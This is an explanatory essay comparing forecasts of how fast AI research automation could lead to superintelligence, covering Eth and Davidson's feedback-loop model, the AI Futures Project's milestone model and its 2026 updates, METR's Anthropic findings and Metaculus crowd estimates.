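The models start from a feedback loop in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does research faster. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson explain that whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

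In the simplest version, AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Suppose software quality doubles r times whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI doing that research is also twice as productive, so the time each doubling takes changes by a factor of

b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

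If r is above 1, b is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, each takes longer. Here are two cases that both start with a doubling in six months:

| Doubling | Accelerating (r ≈ 2.1, b = 0.7) | Fading (r ≈ 0.8, b = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 4.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 5th | 1.4 months | 12.4 months |
| 10th | 1 week | 31 months |
| Total for all ten | 19 months | 13 years |

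An observer couldn't tell these two cases apart during the first doubling, but one takes less than two years and the other takes 13.

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, OpenAI found that the best image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. If research effort had doubled every 20 months over the same period, r would be 20/15, or 1.33, and b would be 0.84. Using evidence from several areas of AI, and the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, they conclude that r is probably above 1.

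This simple version leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so research speed grows only with the square root of labour. Under that rule, b becomes 2^(1/r − 1/2), and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. In the table's accelerating case, b would rise from 0.7 to 0.99, so progress would barely accelerate.

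Eth and Davidson also consider the months it can take to train each new AI system. They think AI could get around both obstacles, since better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need. That seems plausible, but the answer then depends on how large those reductions are.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a single year. In December 2025 it published a new model with five milestones, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines roughly as follows:

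| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all the human coders at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the company's best researcher and make all its human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
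| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model's main inputs are how fast computing power and human research labour grow, and how fast AI improves at coding and at "research taste", meaning skill in choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the December version, the date of the automated coder depends largely on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. Once coding is automated, research taste matters most, because a company with unlimited coding labour still runs short of computing power to test its ideas.

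The group runs many simulations with different settings, some taken from data and others guessed. In the median case, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last, which is the fading case above. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% b was below 0.7, at least as aggressive as in the *AI 2027* model. The new model also lets computing power grow, so its takeoffs are faster than they would be from better research taste alone.

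With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His adjustment moves the median from over three years to under three, so much of the final forecast comes from judgment rather than the equations.

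Lifland's adjusted figures are very close to the crowd's, but the two forecasts cover different periods. The curve fitted to the Metaculus quartiles gives a 33% chance of a gap under one year and a 55% chance of one under three years. The crowd's gap starts at weak AGI, which in late 2025 it expected in October 2027, while Lifland's starts at an automated coder, which Lifland expected in 2032. Counting from the crowd's date for weak AGI, through Lifland's date for an automated coder, to superintelligence gives a gap of over six years, more than twice the crowd's 33 months at the time.

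### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their dates forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because AI was improving at long coding tasks faster than they had expected. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so the forecast time between the two milestones barely changed.

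The August revision did affect the length of takeoff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time needed to train a new model before a company can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also adjusted the results by hand, setting a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of simulations to allow for delays the model might miss. Because the model did not include any speed-up in chip production, Halstead also capped many of the longest takeoffs at ten, five or two years.

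METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. If both forecasts are right, top-expert-dominating AI will probably arrive months after the superhuman AI researcher.

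They reached the 2027 date in several ways:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
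| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on evidence from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Much of that evidence is also secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and what METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

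Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training compute would require finding better algorithms two to three times as fast. Under the square-root rule, that takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff report informally. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

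If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at double speed, so a year of doubled progress doesn't establish that the next year will be faster still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Models and forecasters that expect a slower takeoff

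Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was an influential early attempt to estimate the speed of takeoff. It divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Davidson's central estimate was a takeoff of about three years. The model's original settings put AGI in 2040, but the AI Futures Project notes that newer data move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because chips and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed.

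Eth and Davidson's later work starts at a more advanced point, when AI can do all AI research. They argue that if the feedback loop is strong enough, such systems could produce far more advanced AI within months, even with no new chips. This claim is conditional, so it is not a median forecast.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, still doubts that the loop will be strong enough, and concludes that it "could still go either way". Davidson breaks the loop into three links and applies the Anthropic evidence to each. Better AI seems to supply much more research labour than Davidson had thought, and research effort seems to produce somewhat more progress. The evidence is weaker for the remaining link, from extra labour to extra research effort. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while the growth of its training compute didn't speed up, which counts against the view that labour barely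 helps without faster growth in compute, but not against a milder limit that takes hold at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them on a fixed stock of chips.

Ege Erdil, who expects physical limits and a shortage of data to hold AI back, is more sceptical. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. His 20% is fairly close to the crowd's chance of superintelligence before 2029, which is about 28% if Metaculus' dates for weak AGI are combined with the fitted gap curve as if the two were independent. Erdil and the crowd disagree about what happens if there is no early explosion. If weak AGI arrives in September 2027 and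 full automation in 2040, the gap is more than 12 years, which is above the crowd's upper quartile.

Data could matter even for purely mental work. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would push back the forecast date for the automated coder a bit, at least if AI-generated data are a poor substitute for real data. Data for surgery or sport come largely from machines acting in the world, which faster thinking does less to speed up. This makes the longer half of the crowd's forecast easier to understand.

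### What METR's panel forecast

In August 2025 METR published a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents, 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, estimated the probability that AI progress would be at least three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029. The survey defined this as effective compute growing in two years by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

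The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The medians moved much closer, to 20.5% and 18%, when METR asked both groups to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

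The survey measures how much progress accelerates, not how long it takes to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. At triple speed, 28 months would bring seven years of progress at the old rate, which may or may not be enough. The sample is also tiny, and METR cautions that its experts don't represent the field. Still, the answers give some idea of how surprising the past year has been. METR has since estimated a doubling, though only at one company and on a different measure of progress.

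The groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to the physical world. Even assuming a threefold speed-up, superforecasters doubted that it would halve or double global energy use in a year, citing technical and physical barriers as well as human intervention. Those barriers could also lengthen the physical part of the Metaculus gap.

### How much of the difference comes from definitions?

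| Forecast | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus gap question, autumn 2026 | Weak AGI | Matches the best humans at every task, including physical ones | 28.1 months (8.5 to 117) |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated coder | Far beyond the best humans at cognitive tasks | Median over 3 years; 26% chance of under 1 year |
| The same, after Lifland's adjustments | Automated coder | Far beyond the best humans at cognitive tasks | About 25 months (10 to 65), from a lognormal curve through the two published probabilities |
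| *AI 2027* at 65% of its original pace | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 18 months |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of the tasks | AI can do all of them | About 3 years |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | AI can do all AI research | Dramatically more advanced AI | Months, if the feedback loop is strong enough |

The takeoff models mostly cover the middle of the period the crowd is forecasting. They leave out the time between AI passing the four modest tests for weak AGI and AI being able to take over coding or research. They also leave out robotics, because they cover only cognitive work. However, the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires AI to be far better than the best humans, while the crowd's requires it only to match them. For mental tasks, the project's "top-expert-dominating AI" is closer to the crowd's definition, though the project counts it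 as achieved when AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which is easier than matching the best humans at every task.

The early part of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence may be disappearing. The November forecasts put an automated researcher in 2027, and the crowd's median date for weak AGI is September of that year, even though an automated researcher is a much greater achievement.

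Suppose weak AGI arrives in September 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI at the end of that year, roughly in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The gap for cognitive work would then be three or four months, about two years shorter than the crowd's median. Physical tasks may account for roughly a quarter of that difference, since in March 2026 the crowd's median time to a superintelligent oracle, which only has to answer questions, was about six months shorter than its median time to superintelligent AI.

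Most, but not all, of the remaining 18 months looks like real disagreement about speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Metaculus forecasters have to allow for pauses, regulation and war. The crowd's forecast also predates METR's published findings on Anthropic, so some forecasters may have changed their minds since.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts much more than the crowd has. A year ago its forecasts implied a gap more than twice as long as the crowd's, and now they imply a much shorter one, while the crowd's median has moved by less than five months. Given that history, the project's model is likely to change again.
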